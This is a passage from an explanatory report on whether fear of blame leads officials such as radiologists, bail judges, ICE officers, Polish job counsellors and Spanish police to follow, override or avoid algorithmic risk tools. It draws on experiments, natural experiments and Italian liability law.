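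In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the AI's result. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when the radiologist used no AI.

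The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions and the patient suffered the same harm, so participants were judging how the radiologist had worked. Jurors in a negligence case are broadly meant to do the same, since a careful person can still be wrong. An opinion that a radiologist forms before seeing the AI's answer is also less likely to be influenced by it.

One possible explanation, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, is that a double reading looks like professional judgment and a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. But the radiologist who read the scan once did not defer to the AI, which had reported an abnormality. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care than one. It is also unclear whether what mattered was the number of readings or their order. *Radiologist-AI workflow can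 be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, says that recording an interpretation before using the AI might be enough.

An agency could apply this idea cheaply by asking caseworkers to record their own assessment before they see a risk score. This would help families if caseworkers thought carefully about that assessment, but those who clicked through it in ten seconds might gain the same protection without making better decisions.

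### From doctors to officials

Patients can usually sue doctors for ordinary negligence, but many officials are liable only for gross negligence, and a civil rights suit over an arrest depends on whether the police had probable cause. Mock jurors who found a radiologist negligent might not have found the mistake extreme enough to be gross negligence. The experiments therefore probably overstate the risk that an official would lose a lawsuit for wrongly overriding an AI.

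Some cases have no jury, such as negligence claims over the work of federal employees. The German physicians are the closest parallel to a trained decision-maker in these experiments, and they judged the physician less severely than the public did.

Officials also have no equivalent of the standard treatments that doctors can point to. In the chemotherapy experiments, the standard dose gave a physician some protection even when the AI had recommended another one. A caseworker who thinks a risk score is too high usually has only their own impression of the family, so jurors might give the score more weight. But most people have some idea of what a neglected child looks like, while they can't read a brain scan, so jurors may be more willing to trust the caseworker's judgment or their own.

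The findings may apply better to discipline than to lawsuits. Much like the mock jurors, a supervisor reviewing a child's death knows the outcome and sees that the caseworker rejected a correct warning. The supervisor may also know how often the tool raises false alarms. Knowing this made people more forgiving, at least in the brain bleed case.

### Blaming a judge for a release

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested how the public judges an official. In its scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The legal scholar Harry Surden had predicted that judges in a case like this would find it safer to follow a risk score than to override it.

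The first study combined two representative samples of Americans, one of 923 people and the other of 1,842. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. The judge always chose probation, so some judges had followed the advice and others had overridden it. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

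Judges who followed the algorithm's advice received more blame than judges who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. Judges who overrode its advice to imprison the driver also received more blame than those who decided alone, by about 6%. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this didn't reduce the blame they gave the judge.

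These effects were small and did not change whether participants would vote for the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, the effects pointed in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, and that overriding it did not much change how much blame the judge received.

The second study also suggested why following the advice did not protect the judge. Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgment assigned more blame. One participant commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief in relying more on one's own judgment accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

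### Why the radiologist and the judge fared differently

People did not clearly blame either radiologists or judges less for agreeing with a mistaken AI than for making the same mistake without one. The results for the two professions differ mainly on overrides. Overriding the AI made a radiologist look much worse and a judge only slightly worse, if at all.

One reason may be that the brain bleed was already there when the radiologist looked at the scan, and the AI's warning proves it could be found. The drunk driver had not yet killed anyone when the judge released him, and he could have chosen not to drive. A recommendation to imprison him was a forecast, so a participant could think it had turned out right by luck. If this explains the difference, overriding a correct face match should look more like the radiologist's mistake than the judge's, because the match concerns something that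 has already happened.

The researchers also asked different questions. Bernstein's participants decided whether a radiologist had met a legal duty, and those in the 2026 study first read an explanation of that duty. Ozer's participants rated blame in general. Someone might think a judge made a reasonable decision and still blame the judge for a death. People may also use an AI warning as evidence when they apply a legal standard, but ignore it when they only rate blame.

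Attitudes to experts may also affect blame. In Ozer's second study, participants with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than participants with the least trust did. Most participants did not trust experts enough for the override to increase their blame. Patients who expect doctors to rely on scans and laboratory tests may find it natural for doctors to follow software, while many people expect judges to make up their own minds. None of the studies compared the two professions, so this is a guess.

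Timing is a less likely explanation. Ozer and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots became popular, but Tobia and colleagues had already found a strong preference for following AI.

Both bodies of work leave out an important kind of mistake. Ozer and colleagues tested only a wrongful release, because nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A wrongful arrest is easier to study, since later evidence can clear the suspect. An experiment in which a detective either follows a false match or overrides a correct one would show more directly whether the public judges one error more harshly.

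### Bad advice as an excuse

In a different kind of experiment, following bad advice did reduce the penalty. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let participants spend their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished selfish people less if advice had encouraged the selfishness, and more if advice had encouraged generosity. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although participants held people who followed selfish advice more responsible when it came from an AI. The result may apply more to misconduct than to honest mistakes, such as a judge releasing a dangerous driver, because selfish people know what they are doing.

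*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also reports that when a decision had a morally bad outcome, people held a human who worked with an AI more responsible than one who worked with another human. An official who hopes that an AI will share the blame could instead be blamed more.

People also judge the organisation, and the results vary between countries. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the government less for a mistake if an AI had made it or helped to make it. But *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch experiment in which 2,483 people held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. The studies also differed in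 the kind of harm, and people may be less willing to excuse discrimination than an administrative error. Neither result shows how much people blame the individual caseworker.

In court, jurors cannot assign any fault to an AI, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. About 36% of those whose answers they analysed gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

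Three participants initially gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript: 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it roughly in proportion to the other shares. The third raised the user's share to 45% and the victim's to 25%, and reduced the company's to 30%. Of all the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the user or the victim, although most of these shifts were no larger than a proportional division would produce. A frontline official is in roughly the user's position, so a juror who first blames the software may end up blaming the official more.

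## Following the AI for protection

Mock jurors judged a radiologist who wrongly overrode an AI more harshly than one who worked without one. Officials who expect the same treatment have a reason to follow an AI they doubt. The best evidence on whether officials do this comes from Kentucky. In 2011, bail judges there began receiving recommendations based on risk levels already available to them.

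### How Kentucky judges set bail

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviewed the defendant and answered twelve yes-or-no questions to produce a risk score. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. The officer then telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a decision within a few minutes. The judge could learn whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the exact score.

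In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give the pretrial officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature wanted judges to release many more defendants without money bail. Judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants this way, although about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk. Albright notes that a recommendation designed to match the judges' existing habits would have covered scores below 4, not below 14. The risk scores could have supported either cut-off, so the choice was a matter of policy.

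### New information or a cheaper mistake

Albright tests two theories of why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. If it works only by telling the judge how risky a defendant is, the law should have had no effect, since judges already had the risk levels. If it makes a mistake less harmful to the judge, releases without money bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

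In this second theory, the judge risks damage to their reputation. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks wrong if that person commits a crime, but a judge who demanded money looks prudent even if the defendant paid it and then committed the same crime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail. The judge assigns a loss of 2 to jailing the defendant and a loss of 10 to misconduct after release without money bail. The expected loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for money bail and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for release, so the judge demands money bail. If a recommendation to release lowers the loss for misconduct from 10 to 4 without changing the judge's estimate of the risk, the expected loss for release falls to 0.8, and the judge releases the defendant.

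### Two comparisons

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when Kentucky calculated the scores the same way throughout. The data exclude offences for which the new law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of defendants might otherwise have changed.

A difference-in-differences comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group. If judges had become more lenient for an unrelated reason, such as overcrowded jails, high-risk defendants would probably have benefited too. Releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. However, the data cover less than three months before the law, which is a short period for checking that the groups had been following the same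 trend.

The other comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points were almost as risky as those with 14, but only those with 13 received a recommendation for release. After the law took effect, scoring just below the cut-off raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points.

The recommendation explains only part of that gap. Defendants just below the cut-off were also described to judges as "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

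### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

The law's one other relevant change was to require judges to consider the risk level. Some judges may not have asked for the risk level before, so the law may have given them new information.

To estimate how often judges used the labels before the law, Albright compared release rates on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If the judges who had previously ignored the labels came to respond to them like everyone else, judges were already using them in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9) before the law. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

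The 80% figure is uncertain because the change from 7.9 to 9.9 points was not statistically significant, but the conclusion depends on it. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having no effect.

Albright avoided this problem with a simpler test, looking separately at people accused of misdemeanours who had a risk score of zero. They had no previous convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, so a judge hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points.

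| Defendants | Rate of release without money bail used as the baseline | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | About 15 | About 50% |
| Near the moderate–high cut-off, after adjustment | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanour charge and a score of zero | 66% | About 15 | About 22% |

### What the judges had to fear

These judges had absolute immunity, so none of them could be sued for damages over a bail decision. Albright writes that recommendations reduce judges' "liability", meaning public criticism and its political consequences, such as losing an election. Albright suggested in an interview for McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

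Some anecdotes support this idea. Albright cites a report that New York judges "routinely stated" in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after his office sought low bail for a man who then killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. When asked about ignoring an algorithm's high risk score, a school therapist replied, "you're just going to let them go?" But none of these people was a Kentucky judge, and the New York judges were describing a legal requirement, which is a better excuse than a recommendation.

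The study of judges facing re-election, described earlier, is more direct evidence of political fear, because those judges became more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain. However, Ozer and colleagues found that the public did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm's mistaken advice. Kentucky's judges may have expected protection that the public would not have given them. A recommendation written into state law may also protect a judge better than one that comes only from software.

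### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

The Kentucky results are strong evidence that recommendations affect judges' decisions beyond the information they provide about a defendant's risk, but weaker evidence that judges were afraid.

Judges may simply have respected the legislature. Elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how willing the state should be to jail people before trial, and a conscientious judge might accept their decision even with no fear of criticism. Respect and fear would both produce more lenient decisions where the recommendation applied and no change elsewhere.

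The recommendation may also have worked as a default, which people tend to keep because choosing another option takes effort or feels like departing from the norm. Overriding the recommendation in Kentucky took very little effort, but judges were making these decisions in minutes, and having to state a reason may have made some of them hesitate.

The recommendation may even have given judges some information. The label "moderate risk" does not specify whether 10% or 40% of such defendants misbehave, so a judge who had assumed the worst might infer from the new law that most of them behave well. This explanation is less convincing for people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero, since judges already knew that they were about as safe as defendants get.

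Fear should have its largest effect where a mistake would attract the most attention, such as in cases involving violence or in the weeks before an election, while respect for the legislature should matter about equally in all cases. A study could help separate the two by comparing the size of the effect between cases that attract more attention and cases that attract less.

### Immigration officers who never override detention

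US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk tool to advise officers on whether to detain people during their immigration cases. The tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE changed the software so that it never recommended release. The change also made referrals two-thirds less common, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine in ten cases.

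*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. A gradual move towards stricter enforcement could not easily explain such a sudden fall. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detaining people it might previously have recommended for release. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse releases that officers ordered against the tool's advice.

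The result is similar to Kentucky's but in the opposite direction, and it is weaker evidence about the effect of recommendations. When ICE removed the release option, it also changed how the tool scored flight risk, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. Officers may have detained more people because the tool now gave higher risk scores.

The overrides are better evidence of fear. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. This is what one would expect if officers feared being blamed for a release that goes wrong, since a wrongful detention is much harder to notice.

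But the officers may also have wanted to detain people. *The Human Factor*, an article on the same tool, points to their political preferences and the agency's enforcement priorities. Even without fearing blame, an officer who favours detention will accept advice to detain and reject advice to release. Other officers may have seen little point in ordering a release that their supervisor would probably reverse.

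In a study Hausman cites, bail judges, who are more independent than ICE officers, overrode only 12% of recommendations to release but more than half of recommendations to detain. If fear of a released defendant's crimes dominated every decision, the judges would have overridden recommendations to release more often than recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain why they hardly ever overrode advice to detain. They answer to supervisors, who can see each time they override the tool.

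### Polish job counsellors

In Poland, the rules made overriding an AI more troublesome than following it. From 2014 to 2019, public job centres used a simple scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The program asked 24 questions and assigned points to the answers. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and employment programmes.

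Job counsellors could change a profile if they thought the program was wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half (49.3%) had used the option at least once, so many knew about it.

A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it was recording all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say counsellors were reluctant to make changes partly because the written justification took time and might attract the ministry's scrutiny.

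Accepting a wrong profile carried much less risk. The unemployed person had no right of appeal and often did not know which profile the counsellor had assigned. If accepting a wrong profile hardly ever leads to a penalty but changing a profile might, the threshold in the illustrative model approaches 100%, so a self-protective counsellor would accept a profile that was almost certainly wrong.

Workload could have produced much the same behaviour. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and in 2015 most profiling interviews took no more than four minutes. Typing a justification might have doubled the length of some interviews. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same program, concludes that counsellors' oversight depended on policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as the mental shortcuts that psychologists usually blame for overreliance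 on machines.

The low override rate also understates the counsellors' discretion. They entered most of the answers themselves, and the person being interviewed could not see the options. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, and one counsellor said she chose "too much competition" if the person's main problem was having no address. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) adds that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

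A counsellor can therefore get a different profile by selecting a different answer, without recording an override, and to the ministry this looks like agreement with the program. Low override rates are easy to mistake for deference whenever officials control the information that goes into a tool. Officials who fear scrutiny have an extra reason to depart from the tool's advice by changing its inputs.

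### Spanish police and domestic violence

In Spain, a mistake can have much worse consequences. Since 2007, police in most of the country have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer interviews the victim and answers a series of questions, and the system assigns a risk level. Women at higher levels receive more protection, such as regular police patrols near their homes, while those at lower levels mainly receive follow-up calls.

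Officers can change the risk level Viogén assigns, but they accept it about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on the system, told the newspaper that it "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the victim's situation.

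In January 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

The New York Times examined reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them and found that 55 had been rated as negligible or low risk. But most women in the system are rated at those levels, and about 0.03% of the 814,000 victims reported since 2007 were later killed. Most women rated as low risk did not report being harmed again, though 14% did. The police's high rate of accepting VioGén's ratings does not by itself show that they trusted the system too much.

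It also doesn't show that the officers were protecting themselves. According to the AI Incident Database's description of the audit, officers raised the risk level in only 5% of cases. An officer who mainly feared being blamed for a death would have reason to raise it much more often, because giving a woman unnecessary protection rarely causes a scandal. The 5% figure fits officers following the AI to protect themselves only if they believe that a low score on file would protect them after a killing.

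Lack of time and staff is at least as plausible an explanation for why officers accept the AI's risk level. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and each higher rating creates more work. According to the AI Incident Database, officers raised the level less often when they felt overworked. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) also mentions anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees, and that each risk level comes with a standard set of police measures, which gives an officer who accepts the level a plan ready to use.

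The state can be liable even when its officials follow its own system and accept a low score. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible, and a judge cited this rating when refusing her a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a verdict against the Spanish state for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her.

Spain reformed VioGén in 2025. Sanz Gallardo reports that the new version drops the "no risk" category and requires police to gather more information about the victim's circumstances. An officer can therefore no longer send a woman home with a "no risk" rating, though a low rating may still reassure people too much.

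### How often officials resist

Kentucky's judges followed recommendations much less often than the Polish and Spanish officials did. If releases without money bail rose by about 15 points from 31%, judges were still requiring money from roughly half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it. The recommendation changed many decisions, but whatever protection it offered was not enough to persuade judges in the other cases.

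The effect of a new tool can also fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Releases without a financial condition rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. Judges may have tried the tool and then returned to their habits. If they had seen the tool as making lenient decisions safer for them, the change would probably have lasted, unless they soon discovered that it offered little protection.

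In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm less often than a human expert, which is also evidence against the idea that officials defer to algorithms automatically. But the decisions were hypothetical, and participants who made the wrong one faced no consequences from supervisors, the press or voters. The experiments are therefore better evidence about overtrust than about defensive deference. A civil servant who distrusts algorithms in a survey might still follow one at work if overriding it required a written explanation.

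### When self-protection improves decisions

Officials who follow an AI for selfish reasons can still make better decisions, depending on how good their own judgment is when they disagree with the AI.

Angelova and colleagues measured this for bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared each judge's record with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or be arrested again.

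They also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants in the city were assigned to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar people. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges therefore helped to show how defendants with the same risk score who were jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. If fear of criticism had led most of these judges to follow the algorithm's ranking of defendants, fewer defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, and no more people would have been jailed.

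Fear can also cause bad overrides. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and their predictions did not improve. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a memorable event, but Albright suggests that such a crime might also make judges more afraid of public criticism. If so, that fear can lead judges to reject advice to release as well as to follow advice to detain.

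The comparison holds the number of releases constant, so it shows that the algorithm was better at choosing whom to release, but not that it was better at choosing how many people to release. The changes in Kentucky and at ICE were mainly about the number of people released. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people to face money bail, and ICE wanted to detain more immigrants. Officials who follow the algorithm to protect themselves will help carry out either policy, and making the algorithm more accurate cannot settle which policy is right.

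Deference would also waste the knowledge of the 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

A court that wanted to encourage only its best judges to override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The best judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. The court would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out, and a judge who feared criticism might make too few for the court to tell whether they were skilled.

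## Avoiding AI for protection

An official who fears a penalty may avoid using AI software even if it would prevent errors, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cases. Avoidance is harder to study than deference because it often leaves no record to count.

### Four ways to avoid AI

An agency's leaders can decide not to buy an AI tool. If they buy it, an official can leave it unused, or consult it and keep the result out of the file. An official can also decide first, then run the tool and mention the result only if it agrees with the decision. Each of these would leave different evidence and can have an innocent explanation.

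| Form of avoidance | Evidence it would leave | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agency does not buy the tool | Legal advice or minutes of meetings, if anyone wrote down the reason | The tool costs too much or works badly |
| The official does not consult it | Fewer log-ins than colleagues with similar cases | The official has had no training |
| The official consults it but leaves no record | Searches in the software's log that the case files never mention | The agency's forms have no place for the result |
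| The official uses it only to confirm a decision | Time stamps that put the decision first, and no disagreeing results in the files | The official wanted to form an independent view first |

Suppose a caseworker runs a risk tool on 200 families and the tool disagrees with the caseworker's view of 20 of them. The files mention only the 180 results that support the caseworker's decisions. Someone who reads only the files will see perfect agreement and may suspect the caseworker of following the tool blindly. The software's log would show that 20 results are missing from the files. If the caseworker used a free chatbot on a personal account, the agency would have no log to check.

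Time stamps alone can't show that an official used AI only for confirmation. Mock jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and that radiologist would leave the same time stamps. The two differ in whether an AI result that disagreed could still have changed the decision.

### Patients who cannot sue

The best causal evidence that liability makes professionals more cautious comes from medicine. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US military's health system, where active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital but their spouses and children can. All of these patients can sue over negligent care in a civilian hospital.

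Frakes and Gruber compared how medical spending changed for service members and their families when hospitals on military bases closed, which pushed patients towards civilian hospitals. The move gave service members a right to sue that their families already had. If, hypothetically, a closure raised spending by 10% for families and 15% for service members, the extra 5 percentage points would probably reflect the new right to sue. Simply comparing the two groups' medical bills would be little help in measuring the effect of lawsuits, because the groups also differ in age and health.

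Frakes and Gruber report what they call "suggestive" evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. According to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, and the effect on total US health spending is limited.

Patients who sue over their care in military hospitals must sue the United States, so the doctors do not pay damages themselves. The result is therefore a sign that a possible lawsuit can change what professionals do even when someone else would pay.

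The 5% figure is weaker evidence about avoiding AI, because the doctors protected themselves by providing extra care. An extra test gives a doctor information and a record that they took care. An AI output can give an official both, so a worried official might consult the AI more often. Doctors also sometimes protect themselves by turning away risky patients, which is closer to refusing a tool, but the figure mainly concerns extra care.

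Whether fear of liability makes officials use AI more or less probably depends on whether they expect its output to help or hurt them later. A radiologist who knew how harshly mock jurors judge doctors for rejecting a correct AI warning would have some reason not to look at the AI's output.

### Italy's fear of signing

Italians call it *paura della firma*, or fear of signing, when officials put off decisions because they might have to pay for a mistake. An official who causes the state a financial loss through intent or gross negligence can owe the state money. The Court of Auditors hears these cases and has its own prosecutors. SNA's *Defensive Bureaucracy and Responsibility in the Italian Administrative System* (2024), a research plan involving Italy's national school for civil servants, notes that these prosecutors investigate whether or not the agency that lost the money wants them to.

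*L'amministrazione si difende* (Battini and Decarolis, 2019) describes how this fear delayed flood protection in Genoa. A company challenged the award of a contract for work on the Bisagno, a river that floods. The administrative court let the work continue because the public interest came first. But if the company later won compensation, the commissioner in charge might have been held personally liable for it. The commissioner therefore waited for the final judgment, and the work stopped for about three years.

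Battini and Decarolis checked whether such delays are common by measuring the gap between the end of a public project's design and the start of its tender, when companies can bid. Officials who want to protect themselves can use this time to collect opinions or do nothing. In 16,537 projects with usable dates, the gap was on average three times as long as planned.

A region with many building projects might have both more court cases and more delays, even if officials did not fear the court. Battini and Decarolis therefore looked at changes in staffing at the Court of Auditors' regional branches from 2012 to 2017. Extra staff let a branch decide more cases but should not otherwise slow construction. They estimate that one more judgment increased the overrun by about 1%, or a day or two for a planned gap of 100 days. The estimate would be too high if better-staffed branches also slowed projects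 in other ways, such as by asking agencies for more documents.

Officials also spend their own money on liability insurance. Italian agencies have not been allowed to buy it for their staff since 2008, and Battini and Decarolis found that most policies cost officials between €200 and €700 a year. *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva* (Battini and Decarolis, 2020) reports a later survey of 538 officials who manage public contracts, in which 32% of those who had trained at the national school had a policy, compared with 57% of the others.

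The same survey suggests that officials may overestimate how defensive they are. They described about 30% of their own decisions and around half of their agency's as defensive. But when Battini and Decarolis gave them four hypothetical cases without mentioning defensive behavior, only 10% to 20% of officials chose the defensive option in each of three cases. In one of those three, officials had to decide whether to wait for a final court ruling, as the commissioner in Genoa had done.

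In the fourth case, about 80% chose to ask the anti-corruption authority for an opinion that the law did not require. The finance ministry had recommended asking, so this looks more like defensive deference than avoidance. If a ministry recommended that officials consult an AI tool, fear might make them use it more.

Battini and Decarolis also found that officials who relied more on a largely automatic method of choosing the winning bid were slightly less likely to be reported for abuse of office. The method was in effect a lottery and gave them little discretion. Officials who want to avoid responsibility for a choice may therefore welcome a system that makes it for them.

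### A shield, then a cap

In July 2020, during the pandemic, Italy temporarily changed the rule to encourage officials to act. Officials who caused a loss by making a decision were liable only for intentional harm, while those who caused a loss by failing to act also remained liable for gross negligence. In the illustrative model, this change made a wrong action less risky and left the risk of inaction the same.

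Parliament extended this shield until the end of 2025. Its effect is difficult to measure because it covered the whole country and began during a pandemic, when the government was also changing other rules to speed up public spending.

A new law replaced it in January 2026. Officials are again liable for gross negligence, according to guidance from Italy's fire service, Vigili del Fuoco (2026), although L'Indipendente's *Corte dei Conti, la riforma è legge* (2025) called the law a permanent shield. Under the law's text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026), officials owe at most 30% of the loss and never more than twice their gross annual pay, unless they acted intentionally or enriched themselves illegally. With these limits, an official who earns €40,000 and causes a loss of €500,000 would owe at most €80,000, which is twice their pay and less than 30% of the loss (€150,000).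 Anyone who takes a job managing public money must also buy insurance against gross negligence.

The law now defines gross negligence more precisely, to include an obvious breach of the law, a misreading of the facts, and asserting something that the case documents indisputably rule out. A benefit manager who overpaid someone by relying on an AI summary that contradicted the file might fit this definition. Officials are not grossly negligent if they relied on the prevailing case law or the opinion of a competent authority. An AI tool is probably not a competent authority, so officials who wanted this protection would have a reason to ask a human institution instead.

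Two other rules affect delay. Italy can fine officials responsible for projects under its post-pandemic recovery plan up to two years' pay if they cause a delay of more than 10%. Agencies can ask the Court of Auditors for an opinion on some legal questions about recovery projects worth at least €1 million. If the court does not reply within 30 days, the law treats it as having agreed with the agency's proposal. This gives officials another reason to seek opinions before they act, but limits how long they have to wait.

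SNA had doubted that weaker liability would be enough, since officials respond more to perceived risk than to actual risk. Uncertainty about how a court will later judge a decision increases the perceived risk. On this view, a clear definition of gross negligence might help more than a cap. However, the Court of Auditors complained at the opening of its judicial year that the new law's wording was not always clear or precise (Corte dei conti, *Inaugurazione anno giudiziario 2026*, 2026).

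Others think politicians have exaggerated the fear of signing. *La riforma della Corte dei conti* (2026) describes it as part of the rhetoric that hides the law's dangers. Court judgments have only a small effect on delays, which gives this criticism some support. Critics quoted by L'Indipendente also worry about public money, because a cap on liability leaves the state to bear most of a large loss.

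### Fear of conflict at work

Officials who avoid AI may be protecting themselves from conflict or pressure at work rather than from a court case. In the German survey described earlier, Artinger and colleagues asked managers for examples of defensive decisions, and 298 gave a relevant one. Avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates accounted for 35% of the examples, and giving in to pressure from superiors for 19%. One manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team, and some of its services stalled for 16 months. Most of the managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for such decisions.

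German law partly explains this, since the state normally pays for officials' mistakes and can recover the money from them only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The managers were also describing many kinds of decisions, including appointments, which seldom lead to lawsuits. A detective deciding whether to arrest someone has more reason to think about the law.

Managers in teams that discussed mistakes openly reported fewer defensive decisions. This could be because openness reduces fear, or because confident managers both make better decisions and think well of their teams. An experiment with 315 managers in a large organisation, reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), helps to decide between these explanations. Managers made more defensive decisions when a scenario combined a leader who did not seem genuine with a team in which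 it felt unsafe to admit mistakes. Either a leader who seemed genuine or a safer team was enough to prevent the increase.

These findings concern managers' decisions in general, but they suggest why an office might leave an AI tool unused even if nobody there could be sued. A department head may not want to argue with staff who dislike the tool, and a caseworker may not want to ask for help with it in a team that ridicules questions.

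### An agency that stopped inspecting

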